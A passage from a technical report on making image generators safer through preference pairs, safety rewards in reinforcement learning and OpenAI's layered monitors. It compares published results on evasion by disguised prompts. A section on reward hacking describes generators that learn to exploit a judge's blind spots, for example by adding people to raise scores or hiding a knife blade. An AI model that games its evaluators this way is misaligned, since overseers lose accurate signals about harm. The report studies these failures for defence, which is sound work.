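| None | 51% | 36% | 52% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| SLD | 27% | 19% | 30% | 71.5 | 32.2 |
| ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 21% | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 71.0 | 32.3 |

SLD steers the generator away from unwanted concepts during generation, while ESD-u and UCE erase concepts from its weights. On SDXL, AlignGuard lowered the share of images flagged on CoProV2 from 49% to 9%, but image quality worsened, with FID rising from 68.9 to 75.2.

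The comparison isn't quite even, because AlignGuard trained on thousands of prompts and pictures while the other methods received only the names of the seven categories. The researchers also tried giving the other methods all 723 concepts. Only 2% of UCE's pictures were then flagged, but its CLIPScore fell to 3, which means the pictures were no longer related to the prompts.

AlignGuard also reduced the flagged share on concepts that weren't in its training data, from 41% to 6%. The researchers tried four kinds of attack that search for innocent-looking prompts with harmful results. The attacks succeeded 43% to 67% of the time on the original model and 7% to 12% of the time on the tuned one.

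Several of the design choices mattered a great deal.

| Version | Flagged, CoProV2 | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7% | 71.0 | 32.3 |
| Without the loss term for safe prompts | 16% | 74.8 | 30.8 |
| Black picture as the preferred one | 21% | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Harmful picture with a warning sign as the preferred one | 16% | 70.0 | 33.1 |
| Adapters merged by averaging | 14% | 69.8 | 33.4 |

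A black picture, the closest equivalent of a chatbot's refusal, worked worst. A safe version of the same scene gives the generator something useful to draw.

The effect of more data is much less clear. The flagged share was 10% with 10% of the training data, 16% with 25%, 17% with 50% and 7% with all of it. Liu and colleagues describe this as a decline in performance as the dataset shrinks, but the smallest set did better than the two in the middle. The full set most clearly improved prompt-following, since CLIPScore was only about 27 with any of the smaller sets.

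A later test was less favorable to AlignGuard. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, July 2026) tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with five sets of prompts for sexual content, most of them attacks. On average, 36.5% of the prompts still succeeded, compared with 12.2% for the paper's own method.

They also argue that FID and CLIPScore miss much of the damage from safety training. They used TIFA, a test with about six questions per picture, such as whether it has the right number of objects in the right colors. AlignGuard lowered the share of correct answers from 79.1% to 75.9% overall, and from 72.3% to 66.9% for questions about activities. Their own method lost slightly more overall. Another method, DES, improved FID from 17.2 to 16.2, but its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, and its score on food questions fell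 from 84.1 to 71.1.

Other researchers have since moved away from fixed pairs. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), for example, scores new pictures during training and reports better safety results than methods that use a fixed dataset.

### Labels that come from the prompt

AlignGuard labels a picture unsafe because its prompt was unsafe, without any judge checking the picture itself. In constitutional AI, a language model uses a written principle to compare two answers. AlignGuard makes no such comparison, and its closest equivalent to a constitution is an instruction to write captions that are "offensive, violent, or NSFW".

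The accuracy of the labels therefore depends on how well the pictures match their prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often failed to draw what a harmful prompt described, and the classifiers flagged only 51% of the pictures it made from the test prompts. If the training prompts were similar, almost half of the rejected pictures contained nothing that the classifiers would flag.

Part of that gap exists because the classifiers have no category for some kinds of harm. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used a vision-language model with a longer list of harms and flagged 86% of the pictures for CoProV2's harmful prompts. But it also flagged 12.5% of the pictures for ordinary captions, so the real share of harmful pictures is uncertain.

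Some labels would be questionable even if the generator drew every prompt perfectly. Liu and colleagues write that a kitchen with knives is safe and a scene of harassment with a knife is not. Yet their instructions to the language model give a silver gun gleaming on a table in a moonlit room as a good example of a harmful caption. Nobody is holding the gun or threatening anyone. The caption counts as harmful because it combines the concept "gun" with a dark mood, and training then teaches the generator to avoid the picture.

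Liu and colleagues wanted the safe rewrites to differ from the harmful captions as little as possible, but the instructions ask for "a very positive statement", which may even mean the opposite of the original. The images in a pair can then differ in mood, lighting and facial expressions as well as in harm, so a generator can lower its loss by making every image more cheerful.

The adapter trained only on hate lowered the flagged share of sexual pictures from 54% to 11%, more than the adapter trained on sexual content, which lowered it to 16%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, such as blood in both violence and self-harm. The adapters may also have learned to make scenes more pleasant in general. A developer could test for this by asking the tuned generator for sad but harmless pictures, such as a funeral, and checking whether the mourners smile.

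AlignGuard's biggest limitation is that it misses harms the prompt doesn't name. For example, the prompt "A cook talks to a guest" contains none of the 723 concepts. If the generator draws the cook pointing a knife at the guest, nothing in AlignGuard's process will detect this, and the picture could even enter the dataset as the preferred one. The same goes for an invented face that resembles a real person.

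The attack results show that this limitation applies to the training pairs, not to every prompt that users write later. The tuned generator usually avoids gore even when a disguised prompt describes a gory scene without naming the gore, because many of the rejected pictures were gory. It has had no similar training on threatening arrangements of harmless things, unless some captions happened to describe one.

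### Ranking pictures of the same prompt

A developer can avoid labels based on the prompt by comparing pictures that all come from the same prompt. An, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AGFSync*, did this to improve quality. A language model wrote 45,800 prompts on subjects from landscapes to food, and the generator drew eight pictures for each. A second language model turned every prompt into yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model, BLIP-2, answered them for each picture. The total score was

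$$S = 0.35\,s_{\text{questions}} + 0.55\,s_{\text{CLIP}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{aesthetic}}$$

with every part on a scale from 0 to 100. The picture with the highest score became the preferred one and the picture with the lowest score the rejected one.

CLIP has the largest weight but not necessarily the most influence. If there are ten questions, one more correct answer adds 3.5 points to the combined score, as much as raising the CLIP score by 6.4 points. CLIP scores averaged only about 27 and probably don't vary much between pictures made from the same prompt.

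Training on these pairs raised SDXL's share of correct answers on TIFA from 82.0% to 83.3% and its aesthetic score from 60.9 to 65.2. The researchers also tried each score alone with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Pairs chosen only by the questions raised the share of correct answers slightly, from 77.1% to 77.4%, but lowered the aesthetic score from 48.0 to 45.7. Pairs chosen only by looks raised the aesthetic score but lowered the share of correct answers. Combining the scores raised both, to 78.7% and 49.1. Training evidently improves a generator on what the score measures, and can make it worse on anything the score leaves out.

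GPT-4 with vision preferred the tuned model's pictures in 62% to 68% of comparisons. The researchers checked these preferences with 58 students, who agreed with GPT-4 78% of the time. But the check used only nine pairs, all chosen because GPT-4 had favored the tuned model, so it can't show how often GPT-4 wrongly prefers the original model's picture.

The AGFSync score doesn't measure harm, so a beautiful picture of a knife at someone's throat could win. The design would still suit safety if a judge with a constitution replaced the quality score. Every picture in a group has the same prompt, so the judge would have to base its verdict on what the picture shows.

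### Reversing a pair for different users

A single ranking of images can't suit people who disagree about which ones are harmful, so Lei and colleagues let the ranking depend on the user. They simulated 1,000 users by sampling characteristics such as age, religion and health, and had GPT-4.1-mini predict which of seven categories of content each user would ban or allow. Three other categories, including illegal activity, were banned for everyone.

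The Sage dataset has 44,100 preference pairs. As in AlignGuard, each pair contains one picture from a harmful prompt and one from a safe rewrite of it. For the safe prompt, the safe picture is always preferred. For the harmful prompt, the safe picture is preferred if the user bans the category, and the harmful picture if the user allows it. The same pair can therefore have opposite preferences for a child's profile and a horror fan's profile.

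During training and use, the generator receives the user's profile as a list of 4,096 numbers, and an added set of weights combines the list with the prompt. This makes SDXL about 6% slower. The table shows results for prompts from Sage, with quality measured on ordinary captions.

| SDXL version | Flagged | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 5.90 | 36.0 |
| AlignGuard, retrained on Sage | 47% | 5.37 | 36.1 |
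| Personalized, most permissive profile | 39% | 6.05 | 36.4 |
| Personalized, most restrictive profile | 10% | 5.51 | 34.3 |

AlignGuard did far worse here than in its own paper. On CoProV2, 45% of the retrained version's pictures were still flagged, compared with 9% in the original study. The retraining used different pairs, and their pictures came from another generator, FLUX.1-dev. AlignGuard normally learns from pictures made by the model it is tuning. The figures don't show which change was responsible.

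The most permissive profile is a 35-year-old man who bans only non-consensual content. Even for him, tuning lowered the flagged share by a third, so the generator still left out much of what he was willing to see.

Lei and colleagues also counted how often a picture contained everything the user had asked for and allowed, and nothing the user had banned. The personalized SDXL did so 68% of the time. The best alternative reached 57%, using a language model to rewrite the prompt for each user and the retrained AlignGuard to generate the picture. GPT-4.1-mini made up the users' preferences, wrote the prompts and judged the results, but its judgments agreed with those of human experts on 84% of a sample of 120 cases.

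Most of the benefit came from the explicit lists of banned and allowed categories. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the success rate was 38% when the generator received only the user's personal characteristics, 51% with only the lists, and 64% with both. Guessing people's limits from their religion or health also risks stereotyping them. Lei and colleagues recommend letting users choose their own settings.

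Harm still enters these pairs through the prompts, so even a better generator can't add a harm that no prompt mentions. A good generator can draw most of the harms that prompts do request. The vision-language model found the requested harm in 91% of the pictures that FLUX.1-dev drew for a sample of harmful prompts. The researchers acknowledge that their method relies on explicit concepts and may miss visual symbolism, metaphor and harms that depend on wider context. Concepts missing from the training data were also harder to suppress. With the most restrictive profile, 12% of pictures were flagged for familiar concepts, compared with 35% for 21 new ones, such as a burning cross.

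### Pairs for a threatening composition

To teach a generator the knife rule, a developer needs pairs of pictures that share the same neutral prompt and differ only in the direction of the blade. Nobody in these studies built such pairs for a generator, but the components needed to build them exist.

Following An and colleagues, the developer could generate eight pictures for each of 1,000 prompts about cooks and guests and have a judge apply the rule. Suppose the knife points at the guest in one picture out of 50, or 160 of the 8,000. A judge that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 4.4% of acceptable pictures would flag 128 violations and about 350 acceptable pictures. Nearly three quarters of the rejected pictures would be harmless, and the generator would learn to avoid ordinary kitchens. To prevent this, people would have to check the flagged pictures, or the developer would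 need a judge with far fewer false alarms.

Editing a picture is a more direct way to make a pair. Helbling and colleagues made their test pairs by editing harmful pictures into safe ones. They started with harmful pictures because usually only one thing makes such a picture harmful, whereas a safe picture can become harmful in many ways. Only about one edit in five passed their checks.

AlignGuard trained on about 2,200 pairs per category, so a set of that size would take around 10,000 edits. It might take more, because turning a knife around requires redrawing the hand and perhaps the whole arm, which is harder than removing blood.

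Helbling and colleagues found that adding the edited safe pictures helped small classifiers learn from as few as two to 32 examples per class. That is encouraging, but a generator needs some extra precautions:

- The developer should edit in both directions, or lightly edit both pictures, so that the generator doesn't learn to reproduce traces of editing.
- The set needs prompts that call for a knife, with the knife in the preferred picture. Otherwise the generator may stop drawing knives.
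- A prompt for a theater poster should reverse the order, as the permissive profiles do in Sage, so that the generator also learns the exception.
- Both pictures should receive the same random noise during training, as they do in Fu and colleagues' method. With separate noise for each, chance differences could hide the effect of a blade that fills a small part of the picture.

The judge that labels these pairs has to detect the same small differences. *ContraSafe-VL* describes a way to train a vision-language model to do this. The model is given one question with two pictures and learns to prefer an answer only with the picture that the answer fits.

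### Pairs for likeness

Preference pairs can teach a generator how to treat public figures named in prompts. For "the president under arrest", the preferred picture could be a caricature and the rejected one a realistic fake photograph. The developer would have to check that the rejected picture looks like the president, since a picture of a stranger would teach the generator nothing about likeness. The developer would also have to test the generator on names outside the training set, because new politicians take office after training ends.

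A private person's face usually comes from an uploaded photograph, so each pair needs a photograph, an editing instruction and two results. DPO can train on such pairs. Fu and colleagues tuned Ovis-U1, a model that makes and edits pictures, on about 33,000 generation and editing pairs. Its score on an editing test rose from 4.00 to 4.01 with ordinary DPO and to 4.11 with their safeguard.

For a rule against undressing people in uploaded photographs, the preferred result would leave the clothes on and the rejected result would remove them. Making the rejected pictures from photographs of real people would do the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A developer could use invented adults instead, since the rule is the same whoever is in the photograph. In many countries it is illegal to make sexual pictures of children, even invented ones, so a developer can't build such pairs with children and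 has to rely on other safeguards, such as filtering the training data and blocking requests.

Consent is different because it isn't visible in either picture. The theater's actor and the neighbor can each appear with a raised knife, and which picture should rank higher depends on whether the person shown has approved the poster. A developer could give the generator the consent record as an extra input, as Lei and colleagues do with a user's profile. But their generator stayed within a user's limits only about two thirds of the time, while a few lines of ordinary code can check that every request has a consent record before the generator starts.

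## Tuning the generator by reinforcement learning

Preference pairs stay the same while the generator changes. If training removes one kind of threatening picture and the generator starts to draw another, the pairs may contain no example of the new kind. In reinforcement learning, the generator draws new pictures throughout training, and a reward function scores each one. The reward function can be any procedure that turns a picture into a number, so a judge with a written constitution could serve as one.

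### Denoising as a series of decisions

*Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, an October survey by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes noise removal as a series of decisions, so a generator that removes noise in 50 steps makes 50 decisions. At each step, the half-finished picture is the situation, and the slightly cleaner picture that comes next is the decision. The reward usually comes only after the last step.

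Reinforcement learning doesn't need the probability of the finished picture, which DPO can only approximate. The developer can simply record the one path that the generator took. Each step on it has a probability under the bell curve, and the log probability of the whole path is the sum

$$\log p(\text{path}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$$

where $x_t$ is the picture with $t$ steps to go, $c$ is the prompt and $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights. Training raises this sum for pictures with good scores and lowers it for pictures with bad ones. The steps need some randomness, because otherwise each picture could lead to only one next picture and there would be nothing to choose between.

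A single score for 50 choices is crude feedback. If the cook's arm goes up in step 10 and the kitchen tiles turn blue in step 40, a low score discourages both.

### Comparing pictures made from one prompt

A reward of 0.7 may be excellent for a difficult prompt and poor for an easy one. Group-relative methods therefore draw several pictures from the same prompt and compare each with the rest of its group. The result is the picture's *advantage*,

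$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the picture's reward, $\bar{r}$ the average reward in the group and $s$ the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards are spread out.

Suppose a judge applies the knife rule to four pictures for the prompt "a cook talks to a guest". It gives scores near 1 to harmless pictures and near 0 to threatening ones. The four scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

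| Picture | Reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cook slices bread | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.00 |
| The cook holds the knife with the blade down | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.33 |
| The knife lies between cook and guest | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.33 |
| The knife points at the guest | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.67 |

Training raises the probability of the steps that produced the first picture and most strongly lowers the probability of those that produced the fourth. Most versions also limit how much one update can change a step's probability.

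The advantage does not show how large the original differences in reward were. If the judge gives three harmless pictures 0.90 and a fourth 0.92, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73. This is higher than the advantage of the best picture in the table, even though the 0.02 difference may be only noise in the judge's scores. If all four pictures get the same reward, the generator learns nothing from the group.

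Rare harms are difficult for the same reason. If the knife points at the guest in one picture out of 50, only about 8% of groups of four contain such a picture. With groups of 16, the share rises to 28%, but the developer has to generate and judge four times as many pictures.

### A safety direction in CLIP's embedding space

*SafeDiffusion-R1*, from May, uses a reward that requires no specially trained safety classifier. The researchers wrote five phrases for safe pictures, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three for unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". A CLIP-style model turns each phrase into an embedding. The method then subtracts the average unsafe embedding from the average safe one and scales the result to length 1, which gives a direction $v$ that points from unsafe to safe.

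The system then checks which way the embedding $z$ of a prompt leans. If it leans towards unsafe, the system shifts it:

$$z' = \frac{z + 0.5\,v}{\lVert z + 0.5\,v \rVert}$$

The reward is how closely the picture matches this shifted text. The generator still receives the original prompt, so it learns to respond to a harmful prompt with a picture that would suit a milder one. For all other prompts, the reward is how closely the picture matches the unshifted text.

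A toy example with two numbers per embedding shows the effect. The first number measures safety, and the harmful prompt is (−0.6, 0.8). Before the shift, a harmful picture that matches the prompt exactly scores 1, and a milder picture at (0, 1) scores 0.8. After the shift, the harmful picture scores 0.87 and the milder one scores 0.99.

This reward depends on eight phrases, and the three unsafe ones all concern sex and nudity. One of the safe phrases is "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons". CLIP handles negation badly, so the embedding of that phrase may lie closer to weapons than intended.

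Relying on the prompt is a bigger limitation. "A cook talks to a guest" would almost certainly count as safe, so the reward would measure only how well the picture matches the prompt. A knife pointing at the guest might not lower the reward.

The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and more than 7,100 ordinary prompts about the number, color and position of objects. GenEval tests how accurately a generator handles such details.

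| Measure | Original | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Bare breasts, genitals and buttocks detected on 4,703 harmful prompts | 304 | 4 |
| Pictures that Q16 flagged, seven kinds of harm | 48.9% | 18.1% |
| Correct pictures on GenEval | 42.1% | 47.8% |
| FID on ordinary captions (lower is better) | 37.4 | 52.3 |

The published total for nudity fell from 646 detections to 31, but more than half of the original detections were feet, bellies and armpits.

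Other harms also became less common, even though the harmful training prompts were mainly about nudity. For violence, the share of flagged pictures fell from 46% to 17%. The safe phrases describe wholesome pictures in general, so the generator may have learned to make everything milder.

The GenEval score improved partly because the training prompts resemble the test. With training on nudity prompts alone, the score was 44.1%. FID got clearly worse, which the researchers attribute mostly to training on generated pictures instead of real photographs.

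Adding safety phrases differs from adding principles to a constitution. A variant with a more diverse set of safety phrases, written by ChatGPT, scored only 10.8% on GenEval.

### A controller for a frozen generator

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, October 2026) trains a small controller that intervenes while the generator removes noise, and leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

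On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the controller acts at every fifth of the 50 steps. The system first estimates what the finished picture would look like. The half-finished picture is a known mixture of picture and noise, so the system can subtract the noise that the generator predicts and rescale what is left:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t \hat{\epsilon}}{\alpha_t}$$

To prepare for the training, Han and Lee scored such estimates with two detectors, weighting NudeNet at 40% and OpenAI's moderation service at 60%. Running both at every intervention would take too long, so they trained a second small network to predict the combined score.

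The controller uses this predicted score, statistics about the half-finished picture and a memory of earlier steps to set a strength between 0 and 1. The system then subtracts a push towards unsafe content, scaled by that strength, but only where the prompt pushes in the same direction.

The controller earns a reward whenever an intervention lowers the unsafe score. It loses reward for intervening strongly or for moving the picture far from where the generator was heading. At the end, it gets a score for how good the picture looks and how well it matches the prompt, minus any remaining unsafe score.

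When the generator was trained with only the final reward, without the step-by-step part, 29% of its pictures from disguised harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 17% for the full method.

The table gives the share of unsafe pictures with the untouched generator, the controller and SAFREE, an existing method that needs no training.

| Generator and prompts | Untouched | SAFREE | Controller |
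|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, harmful prompts | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, disguised harmful prompts | 49% | 20% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, harmful prompts | 44% | 23% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, disguised harmful prompts | 52% | 23% | 19% |

Using the same detectors for these figures and for the reward favors the controller, so Han and Lee repeated the test with Q16, which played no part in training. The controller kept a small advantage on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where Q16 flagged 20% and 18% of the controller's pictures for the two kinds of prompts, compared with 23% and 22% of SAFREE's.

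Quality fell only slightly. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID rose from 14.4 to 15.8 and the CLIP match fell from 0.33 to 0.30, smaller losses than with any of the five rival methods. Neither measure shows how often the controller needlessly changed harmless pictures.

In another test, an attacker started with a safe prompt, switched to a sexual one halfway through generation, and altered the half-finished picture. With the controller, 33% of the results were unsafe, compared with 58% to 69% for the other methods. However, anyone who can interfere with generation this way can probably switch off the controller too.

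The reward depends only on its two detectors, and Han and Lee acknowledge that their system may miss harms the detectors don't cover. It is also unclear how the larger part of the score works. They say this part rates pictures, but the OpenAI service named in their appendix is "text-moderation-latest".

Neither of these safety rewards uses a list of principles, so a developer could not make an exception for theater posters by editing a sentence.

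### Rewards made from written criteria

Other researchers do put written criteria into the reward, mostly to make pictures better and closer to the prompt. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, covering things like the number of objects or the legibility of text. The same model then checks each picture, and the reward is the share of criteria the picture meets.

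They tested this on two generators that build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, and applied it to two diffusion models. The larger piece-by-piece generator improved from 76% to 85% on GenEval, compared with 81% when a CLIP score served as the reward. Its accuracy in counting objects rose from 46% to 61%, but the smaller generator didn't get better at counting.

Criteria drawn only from the prompt reward the generator for depicting whatever the prompt requests, even if it is harmful. For "a man holds a knife to a woman's throat", a good list would include the knife being at her throat. Adding one safety criterion to each list would have little effect. If it were one of ten equally weighted criteria, a threatening picture that met the other nine would get 0.9, while a harmless one that missed two of them would get 0.8. A harm principle has to work as a veto, for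 example by setting the reward to zero when a picture breaks it.

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learn one list of rules for all prompts. Their method, from May, needs only 256 pairs of pictures and a record of which picture people preferred in each. Gemini 3 Flash explains the preferences and turns its explanations into general rules. A vision-language model then scores each picture on each rule by its probability of answering yes. The picture's total score is

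$$S = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the score on rule $j$ and $w_j$ the weight of that rule. The researchers fit the weights so that the preferred picture tends to get the higher total, with a penalty that removes rules that add little. Gemini then studies the pairs that the list still ranks wrongly and proposes more rules.

The paper prints four lists of 15 to 22 rules each, made with two judges and two collections of human preferences. The table paraphrases some of the rules. Weights are comparable only within a list.

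| Learned rule | List | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Use realistic and sophisticated lighting and color | Small judge, HPSv3 preferences | 1.52 |
| Keep the subject coherent | Small judge, HPSv3 preferences | 1.32 |
| Make the requested person recognizable | Small judge, PickScore preferences | 0.44 |
| Show the state of dress that the prompt asks for | Small judge, PickScore preferences | 0.32 |
| Follow the prompt literally instead of sanitizing it | Small judge, PickScore preferences | 0.30 |
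| Put a public figure's exact facial features before technical quality | Larger judge, PickScore preferences | 1.63 |

None of the rules forbids a harm, although the researchers' instructions to Gemini mention the absence of violent, adult and political content as one aspect of quality. Either Gemini rarely proposed rules against such content, or those rules did little to predict what people chose. Several of the learned rules conflict with principles about real people. For example, a generator trained on the PickScore lists would probably get better at making fake photographs of politicians.

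The instructions to the judge would also cause problems, because the judge must treat a rule as met when the rule mentions something that the prompt doesn't. A ban on pointing knives at people would therefore count as met for the prompt "a cook talks to a guest", whatever the picture showed.

Kao and colleagues tested how often the rules agreed with experts' choices between two pictures. The last column gives the better of the two lists for each judge.

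| Judge | Comparing the pictures directly | Scoring each with learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 71.4% |

Random guessing would score 50%, and even the best combination disagreed with the experts in more than a quarter of cases. The rules helped the strongest judge least. HPSv3, a scoring model trained on a large collection of human preferences, reached 59.4% on the same test. On pictures from its own collection, it reached 74.0%, higher than the learned rules with any judge.

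Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, use no rules at all. Their method, from April, shows a picture to Qwen3-VL-32B, asks for a description, and measures how probable the user's own prompt would be as the answer:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(c_i \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1},\,x,\,q)$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the prompt's words or parts of words, $x$ is the picture, and $q$ is the request for a description. If the prompt mentions a red cup and the cup in the picture is green, the word "red" becomes less probable and the reward falls.

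This tuning made the generator follow prompts better. A Gemini model preferred the tuned version of Z-Image in 61.5% of comparisons and the original in 34.7%, and the GenEval score rose from 0.75 to 0.82. But the reward mainly measures whether the picture contains what the prompt mentions. It barely penalizes an extra knife in a picture for the prompt "a cook talks to a guest", because the prompt is still almost as likely a description of the picture.

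Liu and colleagues also asked the same vision-language model to write a score for each picture. After training on these scores, the generator did slightly worse than the original, winning 28.0% of comparisons and losing 31.3%. The vision-language model often gave every picture for a prompt the same score, which leaves a group-relative method with nothing to learn from. A safety judge that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" could easily have the same problem. The probability it assigns to "safe" would make a better reward than its answer.

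### Reward hacking

Kao and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv3 as the reward. One prompt was for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 training steps, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. The researchers think such scoring models give higher scores to pictures with bright light, strong contrast or people.

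The damage also showed in one of their two tests of prompt-following.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench++, short prompts | TIIF, short prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 58.8 | 68.8 |
| Rules learned from HPSv3 preferences | 62.7 | 71.6 |

Tuning with HPSv3 made the generator worse than the untuned version on UniGenBench++ but better on TIIF, so a developer who looked only at TIIF would have missed the problem.

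*SafeDiffusion-R1* reports a more extreme case, an experiment in which the reward was the CLIP match with a harmful prompt, multiplied by −1, and training included no ordinary prompts. The average nudity score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 91 to 167, and the pictures lost their structure and natural colors. A shapeless image gets a high reward under this setup because it doesn't match any harmful prompt.

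### How a blind spot becomes a training target

Suppose a judge catches 80 of the 100 violations in 1,000 pictures. Training then eliminates all the kinds of violations that the judge catches. The generator still draws the 20 that the judge missed, perhaps because a hand covers most of the knife. The judge now reports no violations, so its recall on the new pictures is zero, even though the judge hasn't changed.

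The number of missed violations can also grow, because they are rewarded like good pictures. If a prompt asks for a raised knife, covering the blade with a hand may be an easy way to satisfy both the prompt and the judge. Training will then make such pictures more common.

Han and Lee measured a mild decline of this kind. The network that predicts the unsafe score missed 4% of unsafe cases when the generator ran alone and 6% when the controller was steering it. The network missed 17% when an attacker designed changes to defeat both it and the controller.

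Using several judges makes it harder for the generator to raise its reward by exploiting one judge's mistakes. Han and Lee tested this for image quality by removing the final reward, which covers appearance, match to the prompt and remaining harm. FID worsened from 15.8 to 18.4, while the share of unsafe pictures from disguised prompts rose only from 17% to 19%. Several judges help less if they share a weakness, and vision-language models often misread the same pictures.

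Developers can also penalize the generator for drifting from its original version:

$$R' = R - \beta D$$

where $D$ measures how much the two versions' predictions differ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, $\beta$ was 0.5 and the drift stayed small throughout. Kao and colleagues list a value of 0.01 for their training setup, and the generator still learned to exploit HPSv3. Neither study compares training with and without the penalty, so the benefit is hard to judge. A strong penalty also holds back the changes that the developer wants.

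Fresh human checks would catch mistakes that all the automatic judges share. Kao and colleagues showed 30 people 20 prompts and asked them to choose among pictures from four versions of the generator. The participants picked the version trained with learned rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. That is good evidence of better pictures, but the check came after training and did not measure harm. The safety results in the other two studies come from automatic detectors.

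During training, a developer could instead have people regularly inspect a random sample of the pictures that the judge has passed. In the example with 20 missed violations, 920 pictures remain after training removes the other 80. A sample of 300 would contain six or seven violations, enough to reveal the problem before more training makes it worse.

### Written harm principles as a reward

None of these studies runs the whole process from written harm principles through a vision-language judge to a tuned generator. AlignGuard, which takes its labels from the prompts, doesn't either.

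| Study | Written input to the reward | Concerns harm | Vision-language judge | Tunes the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeDiffusion-R1*, main method | Eight phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| *SafeDiffusion-R1*, variant with LLaVA | Descriptions of unwanted pictures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Han and Lee | No principles | Yes | No | No, only a controller |
| Feng and colleagues | Ten criteria per prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
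| Kao and colleagues | 15 to 22 learned rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | The prompt | No | Yes | Yes |

The variant with LLaVA comes closest. Its basic reward was higher for pictures that matched ordinary prompts and lower for pictures that matched harmful ones. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, then checked whether each picture fitted a description of unwanted content. If it did, the reward fell by a fixed amount, such as five points. This is a large penalty, since the reward for an ordinary picture is around 0.3.

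Adding LLaVA lowered the average nudity score from 0.246 to 0.151, but FID worsened from 99.6 to 103.4. The main method, with its safety direction, reached a nudity score of 0.002 and an FID of 98.5.

The researchers report that the penalty sometimes hit safe but borderline pictures and made training unstable. They attribute this partly to the penalty being all-or-nothing, which makes it impossible to calculate how a small change to the picture would change the penalty. That shouldn't matter much, because reinforcement learning needs only a number for each picture. The size of the penalty seems a more likely cause. When one picture in a group loses five points, the differences among the other pictures' scores almost disappear.

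This experiment covered only nudity and used one judge and simple descriptions instead of rules with conditions and exceptions, so it doesn't show that a judge with a constitution would provide a worse reward than a direction in CLIP's embedding space.

For the knife rule, a developer could combine parts of these methods. The judge would give its probability of yes for each of the four preconditions. A picture breaks the rule only if it meets all four, so the lowest probability, $v$, can stand for the strength of the evidence against it. The reward could then be

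$$R = m\,(1 - v)$$

where $m$ measures the match with the prompt from 0 to 1. Suppose a picture has a match of 0.9 and the answers are 0.95, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.85. Then $v$ is 0.85 and the reward is about 0.14. If the blade points at a loaf of bread instead and the third answer drops to 0.1, the reward is 0.81.

This formula works as a soft veto and still distinguishes between pictures that a yes-or-no verdict would treat alike. For a theater poster, fixed code would have to switch to the rule for fiction before calculating the reward. None of these studies tested such a reward.

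Time is another obstacle. *SafeDiffusion-R1* uses roughly 9,000 prompts with 16 pictures for each, or 144,000 pictures in total. Checking their preconditions once with CLUE, at 22 seconds per picture, would take one chip about 880 hours. A small network could learn to predict the judge's scores, as Han and Lee did with their detectors. The developer would then have to keep testing that network against the full judge, because the network would learn from the original generator's pictures, and training would gradually change the pictures the generator makes.

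## Checking the whole system before and after release

Even a well-tuned generator will occasionally draw a knife pointing at a guest, so companies that host their own generators add checks around them. OpenAI describes its checks in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

### How ChatGPT checks a picture

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September, OpenAI describes this sequence:

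1. A language model compares the request with the company's policies and can refuse it.
2. A *monitor*, a vision-language model that applies the content policies, checks the text and any pictures on their way into the generator.
3. The generator draws the picture.
4. The monitor checks the result before the user sees it.

If the monitor finds a violation at either point, the user gets no picture. To detect malicious edits, the system also examines each uploaded picture together with its instructions, since either can look harmless on its own.

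When OpenAI (2025) replaced DALL-E in ChatGPT, it moved from a diffusion model to a generator embedded in the chat model. Checks on requests and finished pictures work with either kind of generator.

### Two checks that miss different pictures

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports what each check contributes. OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and the consensus determined whether it broke a rule. OpenAI calculated which violations each check would have caught on its own.

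The generator has two modes. In thinking mode, it reasons about the request before making an image, and OpenAI has trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. Because this mode produced few violations, OpenAI ran the prompts more than once.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
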